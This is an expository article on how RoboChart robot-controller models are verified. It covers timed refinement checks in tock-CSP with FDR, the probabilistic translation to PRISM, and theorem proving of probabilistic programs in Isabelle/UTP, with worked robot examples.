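# Ana Cavalcanti and the verification of probabilistic and timed robot behaviour in RoboChart

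## RoboChart models and the checking of time limits

RoboChart is a diagram language for the software that controls robots. An engineer draws the controller as a state machine (a set of states joined by arrows), and a companion program, RoboTool, translates the drawing into mathematics that other tools can check automatically. Ana Cavalcanti, a professor at the University of York, leads RoboChart's development as director of RoboStar, a centre for software engineering in robotics. The group developed RoboChart because the state machines that roboticists already draw have no precise meaning, and their timing is often described separately in plain English.

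In *RoboChart*, the main account of the language, Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) describe a published diagram of a foraging robot that picks up objects and carries them towards a nest, sometimes passing them to another robot on the way. The diagram does not mark the starting state or show when the robot gives up waiting for a partner, so two careful programmers could build different robots from it. In *Modelling and Verification of Timed Robotic Controllers*, Ribeiro, Miyazawa and colleagues (2017) had similar trouble with a swarm robot that pushes tall objects. Even with the implementation details, they could not tell whether someone else could build the controller correctly from its description.

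### The parts of a model

The outermost part of a RoboChart model is the module, which contains exactly one robotic platform and at least one controller. The platform represents the hardware only by what the software can use: variables such as the distance travelled, operations such as `move`, and events such as the detection of an obstacle. It does not include physical parts such as motors and lenses. Each controller contains one or more state machines, which run in parallel.

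In a state machine, a state can have actions that run on entry, while it is active and on exit. A transition leads from one state to another and can carry a trigger (an event that sets it off), a guard (a condition that must be true) and an action. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that drives in a square. One transition has the trigger `collisionDetected` and the guard `since(C) < 3`, so the robot reacts to a collision only if clock C shows less than 3. Another transition has no trigger and occurs when the clock reaches 5. The robot then stops driving straight and starts to turn, and the action `segment = segment + 1` counts one finished side. The robot stops after four sides.

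RoboChart borrows most of this from UML, the standard family of software diagrams, but omits much of it. For example, arrows cannot cross the border of a nested state. This lets RoboTool work out the meaning of each state separately and then combine the results.

### Processes and refinement

Model checking automatically examines every reachable state of a finite model to decide whether a property holds. To show that the foraging robot's software never deadlocks, a model checker confirms that something can still happen in every state the software can reach, whereas a simulation visits only some of those states.

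The foraging model also contains a nondeterministic choice, meaning one left open without probabilities for the options. On its way to the nest, the robot takes one transition if it has stored its object and another if it has travelled further than a set limit. When both conditions are true, the model doesn't specify which transition the robot takes. The original drawing had the same gap, which Miyazawa and colleagues found only by analysing their RoboChart version. Any property they establish for the model remains true however a programmer later resolves the choice.

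RoboTool translates RoboChart models into CSP, a notation for communicating processes. A process is a pattern of events. For example, `StopCall -> StopRet -> SKIP` is the process that calls the stop operation, receives its return and terminates. Every state, machine and controller becomes a process, and these processes run in parallel and synchronise on shared events. A separate memory process holds the variables and enforces the guards. In the square-driving robot, it permits the final transition only when `segment` equals 4.

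The specification is also a CSP process, so it can be compared with the model. A model refines its specification when the specification allows every behaviour of the model. If the specification lets the robot turn left or right at an obstacle, a controller that always turns left refines it, but one that sometimes reverses does not. The model checker FDR tests for refinement.

If refinement compares only sequences of events, a robot that never does anything refines every specification, because doing nothing is the start of every permitted sequence. FDR therefore offers a stricter comparison, failures-divergences refinement, which also considers which events a process can refuse at each point and whether it can fall into endless internal activity.

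### Clocks, budgets and deadlines

RoboChart has a small set of constructs for time, and engineers write them directly on the state machine.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `#C` | reset clock C |
| `since(C)` | time since the last reset of C |
| `sinceEntry(S)` | time since the machine entered state S |
| `wait(d)` | a budget: d time units pass here |
| `A <{d}` | a deadline: action A must finish within d time units |
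| `e <{d}` | a deadline: event e must happen within d time units |

The square-driving robot resets its clock at the start of each side, drives for 5 time units and turns for 2. A `wait(2)` follows the operation that dodges an obstacle, to allow for the time the manoeuvre takes. The guard `since(C) < 3` prevents the robot from starting this manoeuvre so late that it would run into the next turn. The `stop` event has a deadline of zero, so the platform must accept it immediately.

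In a RoboChart model, a budget makes time pass and a deadline limits how much time can pass, but neither is a measurement of the real robot. If an engineer budgets 2 time units for a manoeuvre that takes the robot 3, the checker's result will be correct for the model but may not hold for the robot.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a timed version of CSP to define these constructs. RoboTool encodes the result for FDR in tock-CSP, in which an event named tock marks each unit of time and all other events take no time. All parallel processes must perform tock together, so the whole model shares one clock. A process that is waiting for an event can either perform that event or perform tock and keep waiting. Internal steps have priority over tock, so the software cannot idle while it has internal work to do.

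Suppose a specification requires an odometer reading within two time units of an obstacle. This sequence satisfies it:

`obstacle, tock, tock, odometer`

This one does not:

`obstacle, tock, tock, tock`

After the second tock, the specification does not permit another. A model that can perform a third has a behaviour outside the specification, so refinement fails. FDR prints the sequence as a counterexample, in which the last tock marks the missed deadline.

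When a deadline is written inside the model, RoboTool runs the action alongside a process that permits at most d tocks. If the action cannot finish in time, the model reaches a point where time cannot advance, which Miyazawa and colleagues call a timelock. A physical robot cannot stop time, so a timelock indicates that the design depends on something its surroundings may not provide. Their model of a chemical-detecting robot has two possible timelocks. One occurs before the first event, because the software must call `randomWalk` immediately, and the other occurs straight after the call, because the operation must return at once. The design meets its deadlines only if the platform always accepts the call and the call takes no time. RoboTool automatically generates a check for timelocks, which tests that the model can never refuse a tock.

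A clock that counts upwards has no largest value, and FDR cannot explore an unbounded counter. The translation therefore gives each comparison, such as `since(C) >= 5`, its own true-or-false variable. A helper process sets this variable to false each time the clock is reset and to true once five time units have passed. This works because RoboChart allows clocks to be compared only with constants.

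### A command to stop

RoboStar's *Exploration* applies all this to a robot that looks for its charging station, avoids obstacles and obeys a command to stop. Requirement R1 is that the robot stops once it receives a command. RoboStar gave this a strict reading: the software must call the stop operation, and the call must return, before any time passes. The specification begins with the process for the call itself:

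`StopOp = StopCall -> StopRet -> SKIP`

RoboStar placed this line outside the part of the script in which FDR inserts tocks automatically, so no tock can slip in between the call and its return. The requirement then reads:

`R1 = CHAOS(Events) [| {|VCModule_cmd|} |> (StopOp ; TSTOP)`

`CHAOS(Events)` is a process that may perform or refuse any event. The middle operator switches to the right-hand side as soon as the command, `VCModule_cmd`, occurs. After that, R1 permits only the stop call, followed by `TSTOP`, which only lets time pass. So R1 allows a command followed by `StopCall, StopRet, tock` and forbids one followed by `tock, StopCall`.

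The refinement test is one line:

`assert timed_priority(R1) [FD= System`

Here `System` is the timed process that RoboTool generated from the whole module, `[FD=` means failures-divergences refinement, and `timed_priority` gives internal steps priority over tock. The check passes in FDR, so in the model as RoboStar configured it, no run has a tock between the command and the return from the stop call.

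That result concerns a software call, and the model does not include braking distance. R1 also starts from `CHAOS`, which may refuse any event, so it does not require the robot ever to accept a command. A controller that never accepted commands could therefore also pass. Guaranteeing that the robot accepts them would take a second requirement.

Two of the other requirements were harder to check. R3, on the robot's reaction to obstacles, failed at first because the model could read its odometer infinitely often in a finite time. RoboStar attributed this to an unreasonable assumption in the test, and the check passed after RoboStar allowed at most two readings per time unit.

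R4 requires an immediate odometer reading after an obstacle, provided nobody has issued a command. In the first version of the model, FDR found a run in which the robot changed direction before taking the reading. RoboStar moved the reading to the entry action of the avoiding states, but R4 failed again because the diagram still allowed the robot to wait for its odometer. FDR visited only nine states before finding the counterexample: a call to move forward, its return, an obstacle on the left, and then a tock.

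Version 3 puts a deadline of zero on the odometer reading and meets all four requirements. This corrects the design, but the model now assumes that the reading is never late, and the actual odometer has to satisfy that assumption. In a closely related model, Miyazawa and colleagues explicitly describe such deadlines as requirements on the platform.

### Timed properties without CSP

Few robot engineers could write R1, and fewer would notice what behaviour `CHAOS` allows. Windsor and Cavalcanti address this in *RoboCert* (2022) with a notation based on UML sequence diagrams, in which vertical lines represent components, arrows represent messages, and time runs down the page. They add constructs for deadlines and waits.

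One of their diagrams covers the foraging robot's obstacle avoidance. From top to bottom, it shows the event `obstacle`, a call to `move` that starts a turn, a wait of one time unit, and a second call to `move` that ends the turn. Both calls have a deadline of zero. The engineer types this as a short script, with lines such as `deadline(0) on T: T->W: op move(0, any)`, where T is the component under test and W is everything around it. RoboTool translates the script into tock-CSP. The `obstacle` arrow becomes a process that repeatedly either takes the event or lets a tock pass. Each call to `move` is translated the same way, except that the deadline of zero removes the option of letting a tock pass.

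A diagram like this one is existential, meaning that it describes something the robot can do, while universal diagrams cover everything the robot may do. For universal diagrams, Windsor and Cavalcanti add an `until` construct, which permits any messages from a chosen set until a particular thing happens. Their example allows anything until an obstacle appears, then requires the turning call with no time passing and no other `move` call in between, and then allows anything again. It has much the same structure as R1, and an engineer can read it without knowing CSP.

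The engineer must still choose what kind of comparison to run. The "timed" option checks that the robot is at some point obliged to act, whereas the "traces" option treats tock as one more event in the sequence and does not check this. The tools were also incomplete in 2022, when RoboTool accepted only the text and Windsor and Cavalcanti still drew the diagrams by hand. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), engineers can write simple checks such as deadlock freedom in RoboChart's own assertion language without detailed knowledge of CSP, but more complex refinement properties still require blocks of CSP and familiarity with the names that RoboTool generates.

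### Whole units, small numbers, yes or no

Time in tock-CSP is discrete. The model records the order of events between two consecutive tocks but not how much time separates them, so "without time passing" in R1 means "before the next tock". If a tock stands for a tenth of a second, the model cannot represent a delay of half that. A finer unit could represent it, but would require larger constants and usually more states to search.

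The state space must also be finite, and in practice small. For the exploration robot, RoboStar restricted the natural and real numbers to 0, 1 and 2, and gave the battery life, the turning period and three other constants the value 1. The check would therefore miss a fault that appears only at an odometer reading of 3. Including time also enlarges the state space. When Ribeiro and colleagues checked an algorithm that keeps a swarm of robots together, including time raised the number of states from 52 to 12,045, even though they had restricted numbers to 0 and 1. FDR still finished the check in 1.3 seconds. They do not expect the method to scale to realistic data types, and look to theorem proving for those.

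Properties without a time limit are also difficult to check. Miyazawa and colleagues note that refinement checks cover only a bounded fragment of the usual temporal logic. If the model is small enough, FDR can check a property such as "the robot reaches its charger within 50 time units", but it can check "the robot eventually reaches its charger" only if the engineer adds assumptions about how promptly events occur.

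Standard CSP and tock-CSP have no probabilistic choice. If the odometer sometimes answers late, the engineer can model this only as a nondeterministic choice between a prompt reading and a late one. FDR will find the late reading and reject the model, whether readings are late half the time or once in a million.

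## Probabilistic choice and the translation to PRISM

A model needs probabilities on its choices to record how often the odometer is late. Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2021) added these to RoboChart in *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM*, and built an automatic translation to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities and expected values. The translation excludes clocks and deadlines, so an engineer can now say how often something happens but cannot directly say that it happens late.

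### The probabilistic junction

A junction is a point where a RoboChart transition branches. The software can rest in a state, but it must leave a junction at once. At a probabilistic junction, chance decides which branch it takes, and the diagram must obey three rules:

- Every outgoing transition has a probability.
- No outgoing transition has a guard.
- The probabilities sum to 1.

Transitions from any other kind of node cannot have a probability.

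Ye and colleagues use the example of a robot that carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a station, numbered 0. The robot has no sensors for planning a route, so it moves at random until it reaches the right office. From office 1, it stays, goes to office 2 or goes to office 4, each with probability 1/3. Each move away from the station uses one unit of battery. If the battery runs out anywhere other than the station, the software enters a state named `Stuck`, which it cannot leave.

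If a guard on one of the three branches blocked the way to office 4, the remaining probabilities would sum to 2/3, and the model would not define what happens the other third of the time. The engineer loses nothing from the ban on such guards, because a guard can go on the transition that leads into the junction. In the mail robot, that transition requires the battery level to be above zero.

The junction also keeps probabilistic choice separate from nondeterministic choice. Any nondeterministic choice between transitions comes first, at the state they leave. Once the software has taken a transition, a junction determines probabilistically where it ends. If engineers could put a probability of 0.3 on one transition out of a state and none on another, it would be unclear what the 0.3 was a share of.

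RoboTool warns the engineer when the probabilities at a junction do not sum to 1, but its check works only for plain numbers. Checking the sum of expressions with variables requires a theorem prover in the general case.

### Markov chains, decision processes and PCTL

Two of the model types PRISM supports are relevant here. The first is the discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), in which every step is a probabilistic choice. A DTMC has a set of states, an initial state, labels for the facts that hold in each state, and, for every pair of states, the probability P(s, s′) that the next state is s′ when the current state is s. For each s, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′.

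A Markov decision process (MDP) has nondeterministic choice as well. Each state has one or more actions, each action has its own probabilities for the next state, and the model does not determine which action occurs. An adversary is a rule that makes all these choices. Under a given adversary, the only remaining choices are probabilistic, so every event has a definite probability. PRISM computes the minimum and maximum of that probability over all adversaries.

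Engineers write the properties they want PRISM to check in PCTL, a temporal logic for stating how likely a future event is. The formula `P<=0.1 [F stuck]` is true if the probability of eventually (`F`) getting stuck is at most 0.1. In an MDP, this bound must hold under every adversary. Other operators express "next" (`X`), "always" (`G`) and "until" (`U`). The query `P=? [F stuck]` returns the probability itself. PRISM can also attach rewards to states or transitions and compute their expected total, such as the average number of moves before the battery runs out.

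RoboTool can produce either an MDP or a DTMC from the same diagram, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose a robot has two routes to its charger, with a 2% risk of stalling on one and 10% on the other, and the diagram leaves the choice of route open. The MDP gives a minimum risk of 2% and a maximum of 10%. The DTMC gives a risk of 6%, because PRISM treats open choices as equally likely. If the programmer then writes code that always takes the riskier route, the actual risk is 10%, which is within the MDP's range but higher than the DTMC's figure.

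Ye and colleagues chose a DTMC for the mail robot because they wanted a single probability of its running out of power at each office. The choice of delivery request is left open in that model, so the result depends on the assumption, not shown in the diagram, that every possible request is equally likely. This may not hold in a real building, where one office might send most of the mail.

### From diagram to PRISM

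A PRISM model consists of modules that run in parallel. Each has variables with finite ranges and a list of commands of this form:

`[event] guard -> p1:update1 + p2:update2;`

If the guard is true, the module can perform the event together with any other modules that share it, and then applies one of the updates, chosen according to the probabilities.

RoboTool first normalises the diagram, which means rewriting it into a more uniform shape. It makes three changes:

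- Each state with no way out gets a transition to a new state named `loop`, which leads only to itself. A Markov model needs a next step from every state.
- Where a transition without an action runs into an ordinary junction, RoboTool merges it with the transitions on the other side. This makes the PRISM model smaller.
- RoboTool splits each transition that has both a trigger and an action. Between the halves it puts a probabilistic junction with one branch of probability 1. The split is necessary because a PRISM command can synchronise on only one event, and cannot change a shared variable while doing so.

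RoboTool then writes one PRISM module for each state machine and another for the robotic platform. The mail robot has machines for movement, battery and tasks, so its model has four modules. PRISM models have no external environment, so the platform's module generates the delivery requests.

Each machine's module has a program counter, a variable that records where the machine is in its execution. A RoboChart transition with several actions is translated into several PRISM commands, so the counter also needs values for the points between those commands. For example, the task machine has a single state on the diagram, but its counter ranges from 0 to 12.

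At these in-between points, the machine could start a second transition before finishing the first. A lock variable prevents this. Its value is 0 when no transition is under way and otherwise the number of the current transition. The machine can start another transition only when the variable is 0.

Exit variables are used for leaving states that contain other states. The movement machine has a state, `Move`, with one inner state for each location. To leave `Move`, the software must first leave the inner state, running its exit action if it has one, and then run the exit action of `Move`. The exit variable records progress through these steps, so the command for the outer transition can wait for them to finish without depending on the inner states.

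With shortened names, this is the command for the junction after office 1:

```
[] scpc=Move & Move_scpc=p1 ->
     1/3 : (Move_scpc'=to_office_1)
   + 1/3 : (Move_scpc'=to_office_2)
   + 1/3 : (Move_scpc'=to_office_4);
```

The empty brackets mean that no other module takes part. The guard requires the machine to be in `Move` and, within it, at junction `p1`. Each update gives the inner counter a new value, which the apostrophe marks. If the robot goes to office 2, further commands synchronise twice with the battery machine, set the robot's position to 2 and release the lock.

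In a talk with the same title as the 2021 paper, Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022) counted 12 rules for normalisation and 84 for the transformation to PRISM. The rules do not yet cover time, asynchronous connections between controllers, operations defined inside a controller, or actions that run while a state is active. Data must be numbers, true-or-false values, enumerations, or sequences of these. Ye and colleagues expect most of the gaps to need only more encoding, and call time the most significant restriction.

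### The earlier route through CSP

RoboChart had a symbol for probabilistic choice before 2021, but RoboTool translated it as a nondeterministic choice and discarded the probabilities. *Analysing RoboChart with Probabilities* (Conserva Filho, Marinho and colleagues, 2018) kept them by using a probabilistic extension of CSP, in which `P [1 ~ 2] Q` behaves as P with probability 1/3 and as Q with probability 2/3.

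An experimental version of FDR turned the refinement check into a PRISM model. It added a watchdog, a process that follows the robot's events and sets the variable `trace_error` to true as soon as one of them breaks the specification. PRISM then computed `Pmax=? [F trace_error]`, the maximum probability that `trace_error` ever becomes true. The model refines its specification exactly when this probability is 0.

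This route left the meaning of the rest of RoboChart unchanged, which is an advantage over writing a second translation. But it could answer only questions about reachability, meaning whether the model ever reaches a certain point and with what probability. To find the probability of an event, an engineer had to write a CSP specification that the event would violate. The route could not answer questions about expected values or repeated behaviour. Later versions of FDR also dropped the feature.

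The 2021 translation supports all of PRISM's temporal logics, but it gives RoboChart a second semantics. Ye and colleagues left the proof that this second semantics agrees with the CSP semantics to future work.

### A random walk, checked by hand

Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, describe in full the language in which engineers write probabilistic questions about RoboChart models. Despite its name, RoboCertProb does not extend the sequence diagrams of RoboCert. It is a restricted form of English with a meaning in PCTL\*, a larger logic that contains PCTL. A typical query looks like this:

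`Prob=? of [Finally #l_stuck /\ not #l_origin]`

The query returns the probability that the robot eventually gets stuck away from its starting point. The engineer defines the two labels in terms of the diagram, so the query contains no references to counters or locks. The engineer can also use RoboCertProb to fill in constants and functions that the diagram leaves unspecified.

Their running example is a robot on a line. It flips a coin before each move and goes one way with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p. When it reaches its step limit, it enters `Stuck`. In a variant with recharging, the step count resets to zero whenever the robot passes its starting point. The table gives the expected number of returns to the start before the robot gets stuck, which Ye and Woodcock obtained from PRISM.

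| Step allowance | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| p = 0.5, with recharging | 4.7 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| p = 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.47 | 1.5 | 1.51 | 1.7 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Simple algebra provides a check on the rows for biased coins. Take p = 0.3 as the probability of moving left, on a line with no ends and no limit on steps. If the first move is to the left, the robot is certain to drift back through the start. If it is to the right, the probability of ever coming back is 0.3/0.7. The total probability of a return is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.6. After each return the situation is the same as before, so the expected number of returns is 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …, which is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For any p other than 0.5, the same reasoning gives

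1/|2p − 1| − 1

which is 0.67 for p = 0.8. A fair coin has no finite limit, and its row duly keeps growing.

PRISM's results for p = 0.8 settle at 0.67, and those for p = 0.3 climb to 1.5 as expected, but the last entry in the p = 0.3 row is 1.7, which is odd. RoboStar's *A simple bounded random walk* puts the ends of the line 10 steps from the start, for biased coins too. A robot that reaches an end has to turn round, which adds some returns to the start. But a robot that turns round at the right-hand end gets back to the start before touching that end again only about 3 times in 10,000. The extra returns could explain a value of 1.51, but not one as high as 1.7. Ye and Woodcock do not comment on the figure, which may be a misprint.

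They also found that the model is free of deadlock and that the robot gets stuck with probability 1. Both results are correct. In PRISM, a deadlock is a state with no next step, and normalisation has given `Stuck` a transition to `loop`, which repeats forever. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot can stop moving permanently has to check for `Stuck` explicitly, because the deadlock check will not find it.

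Reaching `Stuck` with probability 1 is also weaker than always reaching it. With recharging, the robot could keep returning to its starting point and never get stuck. Such runs have a total probability of zero, but because they are possible, the formula requiring every run to end in `Stuck` is false.

### The cost on a paint robot

Engineers had already used FDR to verify five requirements on a RoboChart model of an industrial paint robot's high voltage controller. The model contains no probabilities. Ye and Woodcock checked the same requirements in PRISM and got the same result for all five. This is some evidence, though far from proof, that the two translations agree.

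Property P1A covers half of the requirement that the actual voltage always follows the set point. To check it, PRISM built a model with 690 million states, which took 9,795 seconds (about 2 hours and 43 minutes). The check itself took 1.2 seconds. For the same property, FDR needed 2,152 states and about 17 seconds in all. For another property, P2, PRISM's model reached 8 billion states.

FDR's count is so low partly because it compresses the model by merging states that behave alike, and PRISM has no similar technique. PRISM also flattens all modules into one large system, and the translation adds the in-between states described above. Ye and Woodcock want to remove these states but have not yet found a way to do so without changing the probabilities of the other states.

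To check that the software can reach every state of its main machine, they used statistical model checking, in which PRISM estimates the answer from random simulations. For the state they give as an example, 100 runs took about 3 seconds. The method suits this requirement because a single run that reaches a state shows that the state is reachable, but 100 runs would almost certainly miss a hazard that occurs once in a million runs.

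The comparison also exposed a usability problem. PRISM has no refinement check, so Ye and Woodcock wrote extra modules that supply inputs and move to a `Fail` state if the controller responds wrongly. These modules do much the same job as the 2018 watchdog, but they have to be written by someone who knows PRISM. Ye and Woodcock concede that this goes against the purpose of a language for roboticists.

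### Steps and time units

The translation accepts no clocks, waits or deadlines. PCTL can limit the number of steps in a DTMC or MDP, as in `F<=10`, but these steps do not correspond to RoboChart time units, even though each takes one unit of discrete time in the PRISM model. In the random walk, a coin flip and the move that follows take five PRISM steps, while the transition to `Stuck` takes one. The number of steps depends on how many actions the engineer wrote on the diagram, not on how long the robot takes. Ye and Woodcock therefore say that step limits have no meaning in RoboChart terms and are useful only for rough checks.

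In the late odometer example, an engineer can assign a probability of one in a million to a branch called "late". But RoboTool can't translate the exploration robot's model to PRISM until the engineer removes the zero deadline that made lateness matter.

Ye and Woodcock use a workaround for a farm robot. The engineer adds a `tick` event and an ordinary variable that counts ticks, then asks for the probability of a hazard at a given count. The engineer must keep every component in step with the tick, which tock-CSP does automatically, and express waits and deadlines as conditions on the counter. The project then has one model for FDR that uses RoboChart's own time constructs and another for PRISM that uses the tick counter, and someone has to make sure that both describe the same robot.

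Ye and colleagues argue that many robotic models do not need both kinds of time at once. For those that do, they propose translating to probabilistic timed automata. In PRISM, these are MDPs with clocks, which are variables that increase as time passes and that a transition can reset. PRISM's default method for such automata assumes real-valued clocks, but RoboChart counts time in whole units, so the researchers plan to use an alternative method with whole-number clocks.

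This was still a plan in the 2022 talk. The gap remained in 2024, when Ye and Woodcock wrote that RoboCertProb could express timing only if the engineer modelled time as an ordinary variable. Tools for the automata have improved since. In *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement*, Bryce, Musliner and colleagues (2026) report a method up to 108 times faster than PRISM's most capable one on PRISM's benchmarks, although their method is designed for real-valued clocks.

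## Proof with UTP and Isabelle

PRISM and FDR both need a finite model with a value for every constant, and their answers hold only for those values. In *Automated Reasoning for Probabilistic Sequential Programs with Theorem Proving*, Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2021) show how build time grows with N for a small RoboChart model that picks a whole number from 0 to N − 1 with equal probability. PRISM took 4 seconds to build the model for N = 100 and 830 seconds for N = 100,000. For N = 1,000,000 it had not finished after several hours.

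A few lines of algebra show that, for every N, the program chooses each i from 0 to N − 1 with probability 1/N. The program starts with i = 0. At each step, it stops and keeps i with probability 1/(N − i), and otherwise adds 1 to i. If i reaches N − 1, it stops. The probability of reaching a given i is (N − i)/N, and multiplying this by 1/(N − i) gives 1/N. With N = 4, for example, the program keeps 2 with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4.

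Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of an argument like this and can find many of the steps automatically. N remains a symbol throughout, so the size of the model doesn't matter. But a person usually has to supply the main idea of the proof, whereas PRISM needs only the model and the question.

### Programs as relations

The proofs rest on Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), a framework by the computer scientists Tony Hoare and He Jifeng. UTP describes a program as a relation between what an observer sees before it runs and what the observer sees afterwards. A plain variable is the value before, and a variable with an apostrophe is the value after. If a program has two variables, x and y, the assignment `x := x + 1` means

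`x' = x + 1 and y' = y`

A specification is also a relation. If it requires only that x increases, the relation is `x' > x`. The program refines this specification because the program's relation implies `x' > x` for every number x. To check this in FDR, an engineer would have to limit x to a few values, as RoboStar did for the exploration robot.

UTP uses logic to build larger programs from smaller ones. A nondeterministic choice between two programs is the "or" of their relations. Running one program after another means that the first can end in some intermediate state from which the second can reach the final state.

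These relations don't record whether a program terminates, so UTP also has designs. The design `p ⊢ R` means that if the program starts in a state satisfying p, it terminates, and its before and after values satisfy R. Isabelle/UTP implements all this in Isabelle/HOL.

### From possible outcomes to probabilities

An ordinary design specifies which final states are possible but not how likely they are. Woodcock, Cavalcanti and colleagues added probabilities in *Probabilistic Semantics for RoboChart* (2019) using weakest completion, a method that He, Carroll Morgan and Annabelle McIver had devised.

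The method replaces the final state with `prob'`, a distribution that gives every possible final state a probability. It also defines a way back, a "forgetful" function that keeps every state with a probability above zero and discards the number. Now take an ordinary program D. Many probabilistic programs do nothing that D forbids once the numbers are gone. The weakest of them, meaning the one that permits the most distributions, becomes the probabilistic version of D. Woodcock and colleagues write it as K(D) and prove that it has a simple form:

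`K(p ⊢ R) = (p ⊢ prob'(R) = 1)`

So any distribution is acceptable if the final states that R allows have a total probability of 1.

Take a program with one variable, c, for the face of a coin. The assignment `c := heads` allows one final state, so its probabilistic version requires `prob'(heads) = 1`. A fair coin flip is a probabilistic choice between this assignment and `c := tails`, and its distribution is the weighted average of theirs:

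1/2 × (heads 1, tails 0) + 1/2 × (heads 0, tails 1) = (heads 1/2, tails 1/2)

For a nondeterministic choice between the same two assignments, R is "heads or tails", so the probabilities of heads and tails must sum to 1 but can be split in any way. A fair coin splits them evenly, so it refines the nondeterministic choice. Whatever holds for the nondeterministic choice therefore also holds for a coin, fair or biased. For the robot with two routes to its charger, the DTMC's single figure comes from the even split.

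The order of the choices also matters. Ye and colleagues compare two programs. One leaves x open and then flips a coin for y, while the other flips the coin first. For example, y could be the side to which a robot dodges and x the side to which an approaching person steps. If the person chooses first, the two pick the same side with probability 1/2, whichever side the person takes. If the coin is flipped first, the person's step can depend on the result, so the program permits four distributions, including one in which the two always pick the same side and one in which they never do.

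Woodcock and colleagues use a foraging robot to show both kinds of choice in one model. At each step the robot can either ignore a coin or flip it to decide whether to stop, and it can flip the coin at most N times. PRISM gives a minimum probability of 0 that the robot ever stops, since it might ignore the coin forever. If it always flips the coin, the probability is 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which agrees with their finding that the probability exceeds 0.98 at N = 6.

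### What the 2021 mechanisation added

Weakest completion is useful only if K preserves the structure of programs, because engineers can then keep using most of the laws they know from ordinary programs. Woodcock and colleagues proved by hand that K preserves this structure for assignment and for half of the nondeterministic case, omitting the other half for lack of space. They had not yet proved it for one program followed by another. They also found a few inconsistencies in the original proof outlines, but none affected the theorems.

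Ye and colleagues completed that case in 2021 and put the theory into Isabelle/UTP. They also proved that the number-picking program is correct for every N ≥ 1. Their proof starts from the claim that, when the loop is at any i, each of the N − i remaining values has probability 1/(N − i) of being picked. One pass either keeps i, with that probability, or moves to i + 1, where the same claim covers the values that are left. Every pass brings the loop closer to its end, so the claim holds for the whole loop.

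The mechanisation also exposed two details that are easy to miss on paper. One is that a coin flip between two copies of a program P is not always equivalent to P. Suppose P permits only heads with probability 1 or tails with probability 1. If one copy gives heads and the other tails, the flip between them produces an even split, which P does not permit. The flip is equivalent to P only if P permits every mixture of the distributions it permits.

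K preserves sequencing (running one program after another) only when the number of states is finite. Infinite state spaces are a main reason for using proof, but an engineer can't rely on this law there to carry reasoning over from ordinary programs.

### Relations turned into numbers

Proofs with probabilistic designs are also laborious. The distribution is stored in the variable `prob'`, so anyone proving something about two programs in sequence has to supply the intermediate distributions explicitly. Ye, Woodcock and Foster (2023), in *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty*, avoid this by treating a program as a function that maps each pair of initial and final states to a number from 0 to 1. They build on work by the computer scientist Eric Hehner, which had no tool support.

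The link between logic and arithmetic is the Iverson bracket, which turns a true statement into 1 and a false one into 0. The fair coin becomes

`1/2 * [c' = heads] + 1/2 * [c' = tails]`

The new language combines two programs run in sequence by multiplying their numbers for each intermediate state and adding the results. But it has no nondeterministic choice, so it can't express the open choice in the dodging example. Ye and colleagues leave nondeterministic choice to future work.

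Loops need more care because, in a program that flips a coin until it shows heads, for example, no fixed number of flips is certain to be enough. The meaning of the loop therefore has to be a fixed point, a function that stays the same when another pass of the loop is put in front of it. Ye and colleagues approach this fixed point from two sides. If the first guess is 0 for every outcome, repeated passes give 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on as the probability of having finished on heads. If the first guess is 1 for every outcome, the value for finishing on tails shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Both guesses lead to the same answer, `[c' = heads]`.

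They prove that there is exactly one fixed point when the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero and a single pass has only finitely many outcomes. A person can then guess the answer and have Isabelle check that another pass leaves it unchanged. For a coin that lands heads with any probability p above zero, the loop finishes with probability 1 and takes 1/p flips on average. The result covers infinitely many states because the number of flips has no upper limit.

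Checking in Isabelle also revealed a mistake in one of Hehner's hand calculations, for a program that throws two dice until they match. His formula used 1/6 for the probability of a particular matching pair, which should be 1/36. However, Ye and colleagues had not yet proved their results for a one-dimensional random walk, and their loop theorems do not cover loops in which a single pass has infinitely many possible outcomes.

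### Chance and ignorance

The title of the 2023 paper refers to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with a coin before it is flipped. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and new information can reduce it. For example, a robot that has lost track of its position is in one place, but its software has to assign probabilities to several possible positions.

Ye and colleagues' example is a robot in a circular room with three positions. Positions 0 and 2 have doors, and position 1 has a blank wall. The robot's sensor reports "door" or "wall" and is four times as likely to be right as wrong. At the start, the robot has probability 1/3 of being at each position.

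Suppose the sensor reports a door. The program multiplies the probability of each position by a weight, which is 4 for a door and 1 for the wall. In bracket notation, the weight is `3 * [door] + 1`. The products are 4/3, 1/3 and 4/3, which sum to 3, so dividing by 3 gives the distribution 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. This is Bayes' rule. The language has an operator for it that multiplies two functions and rescales the result. Ye and colleagues call this operator parallel composition, although nothing runs in parallel here.

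The robot then moves one place to the right, which shifts the probabilities round the circle. The table also covers two more readings and another move.

| Step | Position 0 (door) | Position 1 (wall) | Position 2 (door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sensor reports a door | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Move right | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Sensor reports a door | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Move right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
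| Sensor reports a wall | 1/18 | 8/9 | 1/18 |

After three readings, the robot is at position 1 with probability 8/9. Isabelle guarantees the arithmetic, but the factor of 4 is an assumption about the sensor. If the sensor were only twice as likely to be right as wrong, the same readings would give a probability of 2/3. The example also assumes that the robot always moves exactly one place.

### Events without probability

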